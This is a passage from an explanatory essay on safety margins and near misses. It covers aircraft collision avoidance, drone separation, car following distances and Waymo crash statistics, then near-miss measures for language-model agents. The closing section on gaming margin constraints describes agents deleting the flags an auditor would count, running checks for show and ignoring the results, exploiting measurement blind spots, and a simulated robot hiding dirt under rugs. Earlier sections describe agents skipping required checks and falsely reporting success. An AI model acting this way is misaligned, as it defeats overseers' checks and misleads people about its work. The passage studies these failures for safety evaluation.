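2. For states with zero seconds left, the cost is 1 if the aircraft are less than 100 ft apart vertically, and 0 otherwise.
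3. For states one second earlier, they calculate the expected cost of each possible piece of advice and keep the lowest.
4. They repeat this second by second, up to 40 seconds before the aircraft pass.

In symbols, the cost of state s with k seconds left is

Jₖ(s) = min over a ( C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × Jₖ₋₁(s′) ),

where C(s, a) is the immediate cost of advice a, T(s, a, s′) is the probability that state s′ comes next, and the sum covers all possible next states. This is the cost-value from Geibel and Wysotzki's work with the cost of alerts added, except that engineers calculate it from a model of how aircraft move instead of learning it from crashes. The penalty applies only inside a small cylinder around the aircraft, but the calculation turns it into a margin that covers the last 40 seconds.

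The resulting advice includes two rules that nobody wrote. In the early version, the system gives no alert when less than five seconds remain, because in the model the pilot could not react in time. When the other aircraft is at nearly the same altitude, the system also waits until it is clearer which aircraft will end up higher, because alerting at once might send the pilot the wrong way.

### What the simulations found

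Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos simulated a million head-on encounters. TCAS had 169 near collisions and alerted in almost every encounter, while the optimised system had 3 near collisions and 31% fewer alerts. This test favoured the optimised system because the simulated aircraft moved exactly as its model assumed. In a harder test, with encounters based on nine months of radar recordings, near collisions fell from 1.13% of encounters to 0.09%, with about the same number of alerts.

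The penalties still needed fifteen months of tuning over nine versions, as Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) describe in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*. The first version reversed its advice almost five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it issued ten reversals in 21 seconds and still did not resolve the conflict. The engineers raised the penalty for a reversal and made it infinite for any second reversal. An earlier version that Kochenderfer and colleagues tested also alerted 38% more often than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways, because the model did not include that procedure.

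With the final version of ACAS X, near collisions were 1.48% as frequent as they would be with no system, compared with 3.60% for TCAS. Holland and colleagues report 59% fewer alerts in their summary. ACAS X itself caused more than half of the remaining near collisions by moving an aircraft that would otherwise have passed safely. Engineers can identify these cases in a simulator by replaying the same encounter without the system.

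All these results count simulated near collisions. Katz and colleagues also describe test flights with 279 scripted encounters and nine months of flights by working pilots. Such tests can only check that the system behaves as intended and that pilots accept its advice. The collision rate for jets has fallen nearly a hundredfold since 1970, but air traffic control and pilot training improved over the same period, so nobody can say how much of the fall is due to collision avoidance.

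Collisions can also happen outside the conditions that a margin system covers. In 2002, over Überlingen, Germany, TCAS told one crew to climb, but they followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend and hit an aircraft whose crew was obeying TCAS. In January 2025, a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C. They were too close to the ground for TCAS to tell pilots to climb or descend, since such advice could be dangerous there. Katz and colleagues write that TCAS performed as intended.

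### Working backwards to "well clear"

American rules require pilots to keep "well clear" of other aircraft but give no distance, because pilots judge it by eye. A drone has no pilot on board, so its designers needed a numerical boundary. They defined it as the point where the risk of a near collision becomes unacceptable. To find that point, they simulated encounters in which neither aircraft took evasive action and calculated how often crossing a proposed boundary led to a near collision.

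NASA's *Evaluation of Non-Cooperative DWC with Open-Loop and Closed Loop Simulations* (2019) compares four proposals for encounters with aircraft that do not broadcast their position. All four use a vertical distance of 450 ft.

| Horizontal miss distance | Time threshold | Chance of a near collision after crossing | Range at which the drone must start to manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 ft | 15 s | 6.9% | 1.6 nautical miles |
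| 2,000 ft | 15 s | 5% | 1.8 nautical miles |
| 2,200 ft | None | 5% | 1.9 nautical miles |
| 2,500 ft | 25 s | 3.7% | 2.3 nautical miles |

Traffic engineers choose a threshold and then try to measure its conversion rate, whereas the drone engineers started from an acceptable conversion rate and calculated the threshold. They chose a rate at which 5% of crossings would lead to a near collision if nobody reacted. Fewer than one in ten near collisions would be a collision, so fewer than 1 crossing in 200 would end in one.

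The 5% figure may not hold for drones that do react. A good avoidance system will prevent most crossings, and the rest will tend to happen when it detects the other aircraft late or turns the wrong way. These may be more dangerous than a typical crossing in the simulations. The figure is still fair for comparing boundaries, but not for predicting how often a particular drone's crossings will end badly.

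A wider boundary also requires sensors with a longer range. To reduce the risk from 6.9% to 3.7%, the drone must start to manoeuvre 2.3 nautical miles from other aircraft instead of 1.6, so it must detect them at that distance.

*Safe separation defined*, an article from the American aircraft owners' and pilots' association (AOPA), reports a proposed separation for small drones of 2,000 ft horizontally and 250 ft vertically. The researchers based it on millions of simulated encounters but left out the airspace around airports. Engineers have also reconsidered what counts as a near collision, because a small drone is much less likely than an airliner to hit something 400 ft away. *A Quantitatively Derived NMAC Analog for Smaller Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020) uses the risk of an actual collision to derive an equivalent of the 500 ft by 100 ft cylinder for smaller drones.

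### A following distance built from assumptions

Automated cars need a margin that works at much closer range. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposes a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). One rule requires a car to stay far enough behind the car in front to avoid hitting it in the worst case. Like reachability, RSS calculates a margin from how vehicles move, but it uses a short formula instead of heavy computation.

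Suppose the front car is travelling at speed v_f and suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at b_max. It stops after v_f² ÷ 2b_max metres. The rear car, travelling at v_r, takes ρ seconds to respond. In the worst case it is accelerating at a_max during that time, and it then brakes at only b_min. The safe distance is everything the rear car covers minus everything the front car covers:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a_max·ρ² + (v_r + a_max·ρ)² ÷ 2b_min − v_f² ÷ 2b_max.

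If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. Here is the sum for two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car:

| Part of the formula | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car at its present speed during the response time | 20 × 0.5 | 10 m |
| Extra distance from accelerating | ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 0.25 m |
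| Rear car braking from 21 m/s | 21² ÷ 8 | 55.1 m |
| Front car braking from 20 m/s | 20² ÷ 16 | −25 m |
| Safe distance | | 40.4 m |

If we assume the front car brakes at no more than 4 m/s², it needs at least 50 m to stop instead of 25 m, so the safe distance falls by 25 m, to 15.4 m.

Comparing the two stopping points is enough because the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, as the Mobileye paper shows. When the gap is too short, RSS requires the rear car to brake at a rate of at least b_min after the response time. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally proves that the safe distance and this braking response together prevent collisions under the stated assumptions.

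RSS detects the tailgating that time to collision (TTC) misses. For two cars travelling at 30 m/s, RSS requires a gap of 79 m under the assumptions in the table.

The guarantee fails if one of its assumptions is false. If a wet road limits the rear car's braking to 3 m/s², the safe distance at 20 m/s is 59 m, and a car that keeps 40 m can crash without breaching its margin. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) describes RSS as ruling out collisions only if all road users follow it. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) explains that the aim is to keep a car from causing accidents, not to keep it out of them altogether.

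Regulators use similar assumptions. UN Regulation 157 sets the conditions for approving systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's attention. It applied only up to 60 km/h when it took effect in 2021, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. The original version requires a following gap that grows from 1 second at 7 km/h to 1.6 seconds, or about 27 m, at 60 km/h. RSS with the assumptions in the table gives 30 m at 60 km/h.

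The regulation also covers cars that cut in. Among other conditions, the system must avoid a collision if the TTC when the other car enters the lane is more than

closing speed ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds.

This is the time to collision (TTC) a car needs if it brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.35 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, it is about 1.2 seconds. Regulation 157 uses this margin to separate the collisions a manufacturer has to prevent from those it may be unable to prevent.

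IEEE 2846, an engineering standard published in 2022, lists what a safety model must make assumptions about in common situations, such as how hard the car in front may brake. It leaves the numbers to developers and regulators, so it does not settle the choice between 15 m and 40 m.

### What wide margins cost

At 20 m/s, a lane of 5 m cars carries about 1,600 cars an hour with 40 m gaps, compared with about 3,500 with 15 m gaps. Requiring 40 m gaps is an even bigger problem for merging. If there must be 40 m both ahead of and behind the merging car, it needs an opening about 86 m long, which may never appear in dense traffic.

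Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, described the same problem for robots in crowds. A robot's predictions of where each person will walk become less certain the further ahead it looks. Soon the places where someone might be cover every route, so the robot stops or takes a long detour. Better predictions would not solve the problem, because people in a dense crowd walk too close together for a robot to fit between them. People get through because others make room. Trautman and Krause therefore predicted the movements of the robot and the people together, so that the robot could expect some cooperation. This lets the robot keep moving, but it adds the assumption that people will step aside, and some will not.

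Protecting the margin in front can also endanger the car behind. Suppose an automated car is doing 20 m/s and a human driver is following 20 m behind at the same speed. If the driver reacts after 1 second and brakes at 6 m/s², he or she needs 53 m to stop. The driver has 70 m if the automated car brakes at 4 m/s², but only 45 m if it brakes at 8 m/s², and so hits it. People may be injured even though, under RSS, the driver is responsible for following too closely.

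The best evidence on whether this happens comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. It compared its crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The comparison excludes freeways. Waymo's cars were in 88 front-to-rear crashes with injuries, 48% fewer than the 169 expected. This was the smallest reduction for any type of crash listed.

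Per mile, Waymo's cars had about half as many front-to-rear injury crashes as expected from human drivers. These crashes still made up about 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 17% of those expected from human drivers, because other types, such as crashes at junctions, fell by much more. A reader given only the shares could wrongly conclude that automated cars are unusually prone to front-to-rear crashes.

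The figures combine cars that were hit from behind with cars that hit the vehicle ahead, but they give a rough upper limit on how often other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars. The human benchmark counts vehicles, and a front-to-rear crash between two vehicles involves one of each kind, so about 85 of the 169 expected cases would be cars hit from behind. Even if all 88 of Waymo's cases were cars hit from behind, other drivers rear-ended its cars only about as often as they rear-ended human-driven ones.

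This conclusion depends on Waymo's correction for crashes not reported to the police, which assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without the correction, the expected number of cars hit from behind would be about 57, and Waymo's rate could be as much as 50% above the human rate. Waymo's method needs no such correction for crashes in which an airbag went off. There were 34 front-to-rear crashes with an airbag deployment, compared with 57 expected. About 28 cars would be expected to be hit from behind in such crashes, so Waymo's rate could be at most about 20% above the human rate. The evidence rules out a large increase but not a small one. It also cannot isolate the effect of wide margins, because Waymo's cars differ from human drivers in many other ways.

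### When counting crashes is enough

Fleets this large raise the question of whether designers still need near misses. A simple formula called the rule of three gives part of the answer. If the chance of harm in each trial is p, the chance of no harm in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3 ÷ n.

A record of n trials without harm therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3/n. In three of Waymo's areas, there were no crashes with serious or fatal injuries, so all three appear in its results as a 100% reduction. The rule of three shows how different the evidence is. The rates are per million miles:

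| Area | Miles driven | Highest rate consistent with no crashes | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Los Angeles, Waymo's record shows a serious-crash rate at least 70% below that of human drivers. In Atlanta, its cars have had no serious crash so far, but they could still be more dangerous than human drivers. Choosing areas because they had no crashes also makes the record look better than it is, so the total for all areas is a fairer test.

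*Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock (2016) for the research organisation RAND, applies the same rule to traffic deaths. The US rate is about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no worse. An 80% chance of showing that they are 20% better would require about 11 billion miles, which would take a test fleet of 100 cars 500 years of driving day and night.

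Waymo's fleet has changed that for injuries. Over the 271.3 million miles, its cars were in about 182 injury crashes, compared with 1,023 expected, a reduction of 82%. They were in 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, compared with 58 expected, a reduction of 95%. Chance alone could hardly explain this. Three is a small count, so the long-run average for the same distance could plausibly be as high as 9, but that would still be a reduction of about 85%.

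The comparison has weaknesses, but none seems large enough to reverse the result. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The benchmark adjusts for where the cars drove but not for the time of day, and it includes drunk and tired drivers. Analysts also object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), so the result applies to those roads and not to driving in general.

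Waymo's figures also allow a test of injury crashes as a surrogate for serious ones, though Waymo does not present them that way. Of the injury crashes expected from human drivers, 5.7% involved serious or fatal injuries. For Waymo's cars, the share was 3 in 182, or 1.6%. Applying the human rate to those 182 crashes would have predicted about 10 serious or fatal ones, so the surrogate was too pessimistic. The share was about 70% lower for software than for human drivers, even though the surrogate and the outcome are both crashes. Three crashes are few, but the drop is probably not just chance, and it is a further reason not to apply a rate measured on human drivers to automated drivers.

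Crash counts are much less useful for judging a new version of the software. At Waymo's injury-crash rate, each version would have to drive about 37 million miles to reveal a doubling (about 25 crashes against 50). The fleet covered roughly 50 million miles between March and June 2026, so this would take around ten weeks, and the worse version would have caused about 25 additional injury crashes by then. For serious injuries, each version would have to drive more than 2 billion miles, which would take about 11 years at that pace. Waymo notes that splitting its miles by software release weakens the statistics. It uses other tests to decide whether a release is safe enough before the cars use it.

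Deaths are so rare that Waymo, by its own account, has not driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison of fatal crashes. Even if none of its crashes had been fatal, the rule of three would put the upper limit at 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the national average. That average is a poor benchmark for city streets because it includes freeways and country roads. At the fleet's 2026 pace, driving 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years, though it would take much less time to show that a fleet was safer than human drivers if the difference were large.

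Even a much larger record would miss some harms. Waymo operates in cities with little snow, so its record contains almost no evidence about driving in snow. The rule of three is also valid only if each mile is an independent trial with the same risk. Human drivers make mistakes mostly independently, but a single software update can give thousands of cars the same fault, and the miles they drove before the update are no evidence against that fault.

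## Software agents: near misses where there is no physical distance

Engineers can calculate a safety margin for a car or an aircraft from its position and speed. An agent that books flights or edits files has neither, so its designers need another way to measure how close it came to harm. Most such agents run on a large language model, which reads a request in ordinary language and acts by calling tools, small programs that look up or change data. The harm is often a change the agent should not have made, such as a refund to someone who was not entitled to one.

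### Four possible margins for one cancelled flight

Suppose an airline refunds any booking that the customer cancels within 24 hours of booking. A customer writes that she booked this morning and wants to cancel. A careful agent looks up the booking time first, while a careless agent takes her word for it. If she is telling the truth, both agents correctly refund her. If she booked three days ago, the careful agent refuses and the careless one issues a refund the airline does not owe.

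**The number of steps left before an irreversible action** is similar to the fear radius of Lipton and colleagues, which counts steps to a catastrophe. The agent is perhaps two steps from cancelling when it reads the message and one step away after it looks up the booking. But the count also reaches zero in every correct cancellation, so an agent required to stay a minimum number of steps away could never cancel anything. A designer can use the count to decide when to demand a check, but not to tell whether the agent is about to make a mistake.

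**Permissions held beyond need.** *SkillScope* (2026) treats an action as over-privileged if it exceeds what the user's request authorizes or is unnecessary for the task. An agent asked to cancel one booking needs permission to read and cancel only that booking. If it can cancel anyone's booking, a mistake could do more damage, but an agent can also make a careless mistake with only the permissions it needs.

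A threshold for permissions is also hard to set. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a code-sharing site, had more permissions than they needed. A threshold set at what each workflow needs would flag almost all of them, so it could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest. There may also be no single set of permissions that a task needs. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), about 30% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, Microsoft's interface to its customers' data, have more than one minimal set of sufficient permissions.

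Measuring which tool the agent picks may be more useful. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* also cites a test in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) proposes training agents to use higher privileges only as a last resort, which is effectively a margin constraint.

**Time available to undo the action.** *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for truly restoring an earlier state. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the agent must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. The airline could reinstate the booking for a while, but probably not after reselling the seat. Undoing an action can also do harm, since restoring an old copy of a file may erase a colleague's later work.

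Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools into five classes of reversibility, then replayed recorded runs to see when a guard based on those classes would have required human approval. It would have done so before the harmful action in all 29 attacks they could trace, compared with 18 for a simple rule that requires approval before every change. All 11 extra cases came from treating visits to web pages as possible leaks, so without that assumption the guard did no better than the simple rule.

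*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a threshold for reversibility. Its system looks for a way to undo each proposed change, scores that method from 0 to 1 by its weakest step, and blocks the change if the score is below 0.8. Task scores rose in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and type of task. The strongest model's score on airline tasks fell from 0.66 to 0.54, perhaps because the system blocked correct changes. Kang and colleagues note that task scores do not directly measure prevented harm.

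**Required checks skipped.** The table compares all four measures on the cancelled flight.

| Measure | Agent checks, customer honest | Agent does not check, customer honest | Agent does not check, claim false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest steps left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Excess permissions | Same | Same | Same |
| Time to undo | Same | Same | Same |
| Checks skipped | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the number of skipped checks distinguishes the careful agent from the careless one. Permissions and undo time affect how much damage a mistake does and how long the damage lasts, so limiting them is useful, but they are poor predictors of whether an agent will make a mistake.

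### The IBM near-miss study

Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, built a measure of this kind at IBM Research. They define a near miss as a run in which the agent reached the correct result but changed data without first obtaining the information that company policy required. They detect near misses by replaying guard code against a record of the run:

1. A language model turns the written policy into short programs called guards, attached to the tools that change data. The guard for cancellations fetches the booking and tests, among other things, whether it is less than 24 hours old.
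2. Wherever the agent changed data, the method runs the guard with the same details, such as the booking number.
3. When the guard needs to look something up, the method searches the earlier part of the run for the same lookup, or for another that gave the same information. A full list of the customer's bookings would do as well as the details of one.
4. If there is no such lookup and the final result is correct, the run counts as a near miss.

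The method tests whether the agent obtained the information, not whether it used it, so an agent could pass by making lookups for show.

One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand and found near misses in 7% of them. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched every label. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex also found all the real near misses, but it wrongly flagged so many other runs that its near-miss rate was 17–20%. The researchers used Claude's code, although they had checked it on only two of the six agents.

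The agents worked on 50 airline tasks from a corrected version of τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. Each of six models attempted every task four times, with another language model playing the customer.

| Model | Policy violation rate | Near misses, all runs | Near misses, runs that changed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 12.0% | 8.5% | 17.3% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 18.2% | 4.0% | 8.6% |
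| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.5% | 7.0% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5% | 6.0% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72b | 20.7% | 6.1% | 8.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.0% | 7.0% | 12.1% |

Agents skipped checks most often when moving a customer to another flight. They most often failed to look up the new flight's status, which has to be "available". The researchers had added the status lookup tool themselves because the benchmark lacked one, so the rates depend partly on their choice of tools. In other cases, agents assumed the payment method on the original booking was still valid.

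### Do agents with more near misses break more rules?

Rabinovich and colleagues found no clear relationship between how many near misses an agent had and how often it violated policy. GPT-5-chat had the fewest violations and the most near misses. If near misses predicted harm, agents with more of them should also violate policy more often.

This comparison is the study's nearest equivalent to the roadside tests of conflicts against crashes, but six models are too few to show whether near misses and violations are related. The correlation between the violation rate and near misses in all runs is −0.44, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.9 to 0.6. Without GPT-5-chat, the correlation is 0.74. Even the gap between GPT-5-chat's 17.3% and GPT-oss-120b's 8.6% could be due to chance.

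The definition of a near miss also makes a relationship between near misses and harm harder to find, because a skipped check counts only if the run ends well. Suppose two agents each skip 30 checks, and 10 of these end badly for the first agent and 20 for the second. The first agent has 20 near misses and the second has 10, so the more dangerous agent looks safer. A proper test would count every skipped check, including those that ended in harm.

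Such a test is easier in software than on the road, where nobody can find out whether a driver who looked away for three seconds would have crashed in slightly different traffic. A guard can run a skipped check afterwards to show whether the action was allowed. The conversion rate is then the share of skipped checks that would have failed. Rabinovich and colleagues had the guard code to calculate this rate, but they do not report it.

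Traffic research suggests four other requirements for the test. It should calculate a separate rate for each type of check, because the risk per conflict varied greatly by conflict type in Kansas City. It should allow for how often each agent changes data, which ranged from 85 runs out of 200 for Gemini 3 Pro to 144 for Qwen2.5-72b. It should report how precisely skipped checks predict the number of violations, the standard that Hauer and Gårder set for conflicts. It should repeat the measurement after an agent has been trained to skip fewer checks.

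The test would need many runs but is feasible. If 2% of skipped checks would have failed, estimating that rate to within about 20% takes 25 failures, or 1,250 skipped checks. At one skipped check per 15 runs, which is roughly the near-miss rate in this study, the test would need about 19,000 runs. A comparison across models would need about 29 models for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5.

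Simulated customers are a weakness of any such test, because they lie only as often as the benchmark's designers decide. Real customers might lie more once they learn that the agent does not check. The conversion rate would then rise even though the agent had not changed.

### Blocking the skipped check, or blocking the harm

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, come closest to measuring a conversion rate. They used the same kind of airline tasks and put automatic gates in front of the tools that change data. One gate blocked any change to a record that the agent had not read. Of the 90 changes it blocked, 70 (78%) were ones that the correct solution also avoids. On these tasks, changing a record without reading it was usually a mistake, whereas only a tiny share of traffic conflicts end in a crash. But the 78% figure includes tasks that tempt agents to break the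 rules, and an agent that repeats a blocked request can be counted several times.

The agents' success rate rose by 3 percentage points when this gate was removed from a set of five, but the difference could easily be chance. An agent blocked from making a wrong change may still fail the task.

Another gate looked up the booking itself and checked whether the airline's rules allowed a cancellation. All 161 of its blocks were correct, and it was the only gate whose removal lowered the success rate, which fell by 2 points. In one task, which matches the cancelled flight example, a customer lies about when she booked. Agents with the gates handled this task correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without them succeeded at most once in 16.

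The cancellation gate enforces an outcome constraint, because it checks for the forbidden result just before it would happen. Cars have no equivalent, since nobody can check in advance whether a lane change will end in a crash. If a program can decide whether an action is allowed, a designer has little reason to rely on a safety margin instead. Counting skipped checks is more useful for rules that nobody has turned into code, or for judging how an agent would behave without a gate.

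Forcing an agent to check its own work can also reduce silent failures, in which the agent reports success on work that is wrong. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested this intervention on agents that produce computer-aided designs and found that it almost eliminated silent failures. However, an agent that stops making false claims may still produce faulty designs.

### Wider definitions find more violations

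*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that checks for broken rules of every kind. One language model extracts rules from the agent's instructions, then language-model judges score the run against them. AgentPex found at least one procedural violation in 48 (83%) of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score on τ²-bench.

Many of these violations were trivial. The most common, with 449 instances, was sending the customer a message while calling a tool. Others were more serious. o4-mini changed customers' accounts seven times without confirming who they were, which neither of the other two models did. It still had the highest overall AgentPex score of the three, by a small margin. As with the total conflict counts in Kansas City, adding different kinds of breach together can hide the dangerous ones.

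AgentPex provides some evidence that breaking rules is associated with bad outcomes. A randomly chosen failed run has about a 68% chance of scoring lower than a randomly chosen successful run on following rules about what to say and when to ask for confirmation. If the scores were unrelated to failure, this would be 50%. A threshold of 65 points catches 48% of the failed runs. This evidence rests on far more data than the IBM comparison because it compares runs rather than models. But a run may count as failed because the task was unfinished, even if nobody was harmed.

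*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) does not count a task as a success if the agent commits a violation in any of six areas, including false statements to customers about policy. This changes the ranking of models. On retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 succeeded more often than Kimi-K2-Thinking (68% against 61%), but Kimi led 27% to 16% when runs with violations no longer counted as successes.

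In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) looked for "lucky passes", runs in which a coding agent produced working code through poor methods such as retrying blindly or not testing. Their score for process quality separated passing runs from failing ones, but they had chosen its weights on earlier runs for that purpose.

| Study | What counts | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Rabinovich and colleagues | Data changed without a required lookup | 8–17% of runs that changed data |
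| Sahoo and colleagues | Working code from a poor process | 0.5–23% of passing runs, depending on the model |
| Cao and colleagues | A violation in any of six areas | 27–78% of successes |
| Sharma and colleagues | Any broken rule | 83% of perfect runs by one model |

The studies use different tasks and models, but much of the variation in their results probably comes from their definitions. Oppe's scale for traffic conflicts ran from crashes to the presence of other vehicles, and the definitions in these studies vary along a similar scale.

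### Is a skipped check close to harm?

A critic could object that a skipped check is only a broken rule, not a near miss. A time to collision of 0.2 seconds means that slightly later braking would have caused a crash. But if the customer booked two hours ago, she was 22 hours inside the 24-hour limit, and no small change would have made the refund wrong. An agent that checks first and then cancels a booking 23 hours and 59 minutes old takes no risk, even though it comes within a minute of the limit. The same objection applies to General Motors' observers, who counted traffic violations with no other vehicle nearby.

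The careless agent did not know when the customer had booked. It would also have refunded a three-day-old booking, so the result was correct only because she was honest. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether agents know when not to act, lists "safety-by-luck" among its failure patterns. In Davis and colleagues' causal model, the truth of the customer's claim is the situation and the lookup is the response. If the agent skips the lookup, harm depends entirely on how often such claims are false.

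This reply is convincing only when the check could have changed the decision. If the claimed booking time is false, skipping the lookup leads to a wrongful refund, but no similar fact would make it harmful to send a message while calling a tool. A designer should count a skipped check only if some possible result would have made the action wrong. The IBM definition roughly meets this standard because it starts from guards that decide whether an action is allowed, but AgentPex's total does not meet it.

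Even for checks that matter, near misses can misstate the danger, because they come from customers whose claims are true, while harm comes from those whose claims are false. Near misses will exaggerate the danger if the agent checks more carefully when a claim looks suspicious, and understate it if liars are especially persuasive. Near-crash records had a similar gap, since they contained few of the drivers who never reacted.

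### When the agent cannot see the deciding fact

Checking the procedure fails completely when no available check would have revealed the problem. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to share everything in an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The agent lists three harmless-looking files and shares them. One is a staffing document that the personnel department had temporarily put there, and the engineer is not allowed to see it. Neither the file's name nor the tools' output shows this restriction.

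The agent skipped no checks, so replaying guard code against its record would find no near miss. Rabinovich and colleagues assume that agents have the tools to make every required check, so they added the missing ones. Without that assumption, violations like this cause harm with no near miss beforehand to warn of it.

Wu and Gong tested five models on 60 requests of this kind, and the models violated policy in 90–98% of them. The instructions told the agents not to ask unnecessary questions, which probably raised these figures. Adding general company rules to the instructions, without revealing the hidden facts, reduced the overall violation rate from 95% to 41%. With these rules, one model still broke policy in 85% of the risky cases and another in 25%.

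Agents also ignore visible warnings. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that 72% of failed runs contained earlier evidence contradicting the error, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. Better checking could prevent some of these failures, but it is less likely to help with the remaining 28%, which contained no such evidence.

Automatic checks can miss failures in real use too. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents in eight weeks in a personal-assistant system with more than 4,000 automated tests. In an audit of 15 incidents, the system's rule checks had prevented none, although 87% of the incidents now had checks that would stop them from recurring. The lack of prevented incidents is weak evidence of how well the checks work in general, because Wu included only failures that had escaped them. But the incidents do show that a system can pass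 every check and still fail repeatedly.

A system with access to the hidden facts can do much better. Wu and Gong built a checker that uses records of who may see each document and which contacts are still active. It predicts each proposed action's effects and blocks actions that would break a rule. It classified 93% of runs correctly, compared with 69% for a filter limited to the visible content, but it still missed 37 of 304 violations. The test conditions were favourable because the checker had complete records of the simulated company. A real company may have no record that the staffing document in the onboarding folder is confidential.

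## How margin constraints are gamed

The agent that shared the confidential staffing document had no check covering the fact that mattered, and it was not evading a rule. Training can reinforce behavior that exploits such a gap, because the algorithm keeps any change to the policy that lowers the measured penalty, whether or not the change also reduces harm.

Expected harms equal the number of margin breaches times the rate at which breaches lead to harm, plus the harms that occur without a prior breach. If breaches fall and harm does not, either that rate or the number of harms without a prior breach must have risen.

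| What the agent does | Example | What rises | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays just outside the threshold | A car holds its time to collision (TTC) at 1.6 s when the limit is 1.5 s | Conversion rate | Predicted for cars; a simulated robot arm did something similar |
| Exploits a blind spot | A car tailgates at matched speed, so its TTC is infinite | Harms without warning | Predicted for cars; documented in a toy simulation |
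| Passes the danger to others | A car brakes early to protect the gap in front, and the driver behind has to react | Harms without warning, if nobody measures the gap behind | Predicted |
| Shifts to harms that give no warning | A car avoids motorway merges by using streets full of pedestrians, whom its measure ignores | Harms without warning | Predicted for cars; documented for heart drugs |
| Degrades detection or reporting | An agent deletes the flags that an auditor would count | Harms without warning | Documented in tests |
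| Does a check and ignores the result | An agent looks up the booking time, then refunds the customer regardless | Harms without warning | Predicted for refunds; documented for a similar pretence in ChatGPT |
| Refuses to act | A car waits at the end of the slip road | Possibly neither | Documented in simulations |

### The seven cases

Hao's robot arm was penalised only for collisions, so it gained nothing by staying further from the pillars and passed very close to them. A car with a time-to-collision (TTC) limit could settle just above the limit for the same reason. Suppose a car has 1,000 encounters per million kilometres in which its lowest TTC is about 1.4 seconds, which breaches the limit, and one of them ends in a crash. After training, it keeps the TTC at 1.6 seconds in 990 of these, which is within the limit but hardly safer. It now has 10 breaches and still has about one crash,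 so the conversion rate from breaches to crashes has risen from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10.

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) deliberately gave a simulated robot a reward sensor that cannot distinguish a rug from a clean floor. The robot moves around a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty, and can carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug. After training, it covered two patches of dirt and took none to the bin.

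A second robot lost 2 points for each rug it used, and 2 more if it ended a run with dirt still on board. It used no rugs and delivered two of the four patches of dirt, but it picked up a third and never delivered it, so it still showed one of the two penalised behaviours. It had also trained for longer than the first robot and learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the penalties may not fully explain the improvement.

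In this grid, dirt that no longer looks dirty must be in the bin, under a rug or inside the robot. Osei could therefore prove that

patches that look clean = patches delivered + penalised acts.

The penalty measures the gaming exactly because it covers every way to game the sensor. Nobody has such a complete list for a motorway.

A car may improve its own safety record by shifting danger to the driver behind it. Waymo's crash data rule out a large effect but not a small one. Harm can also increase without warning. Some drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats more than doubled deaths without changing the number of non-fatal events.

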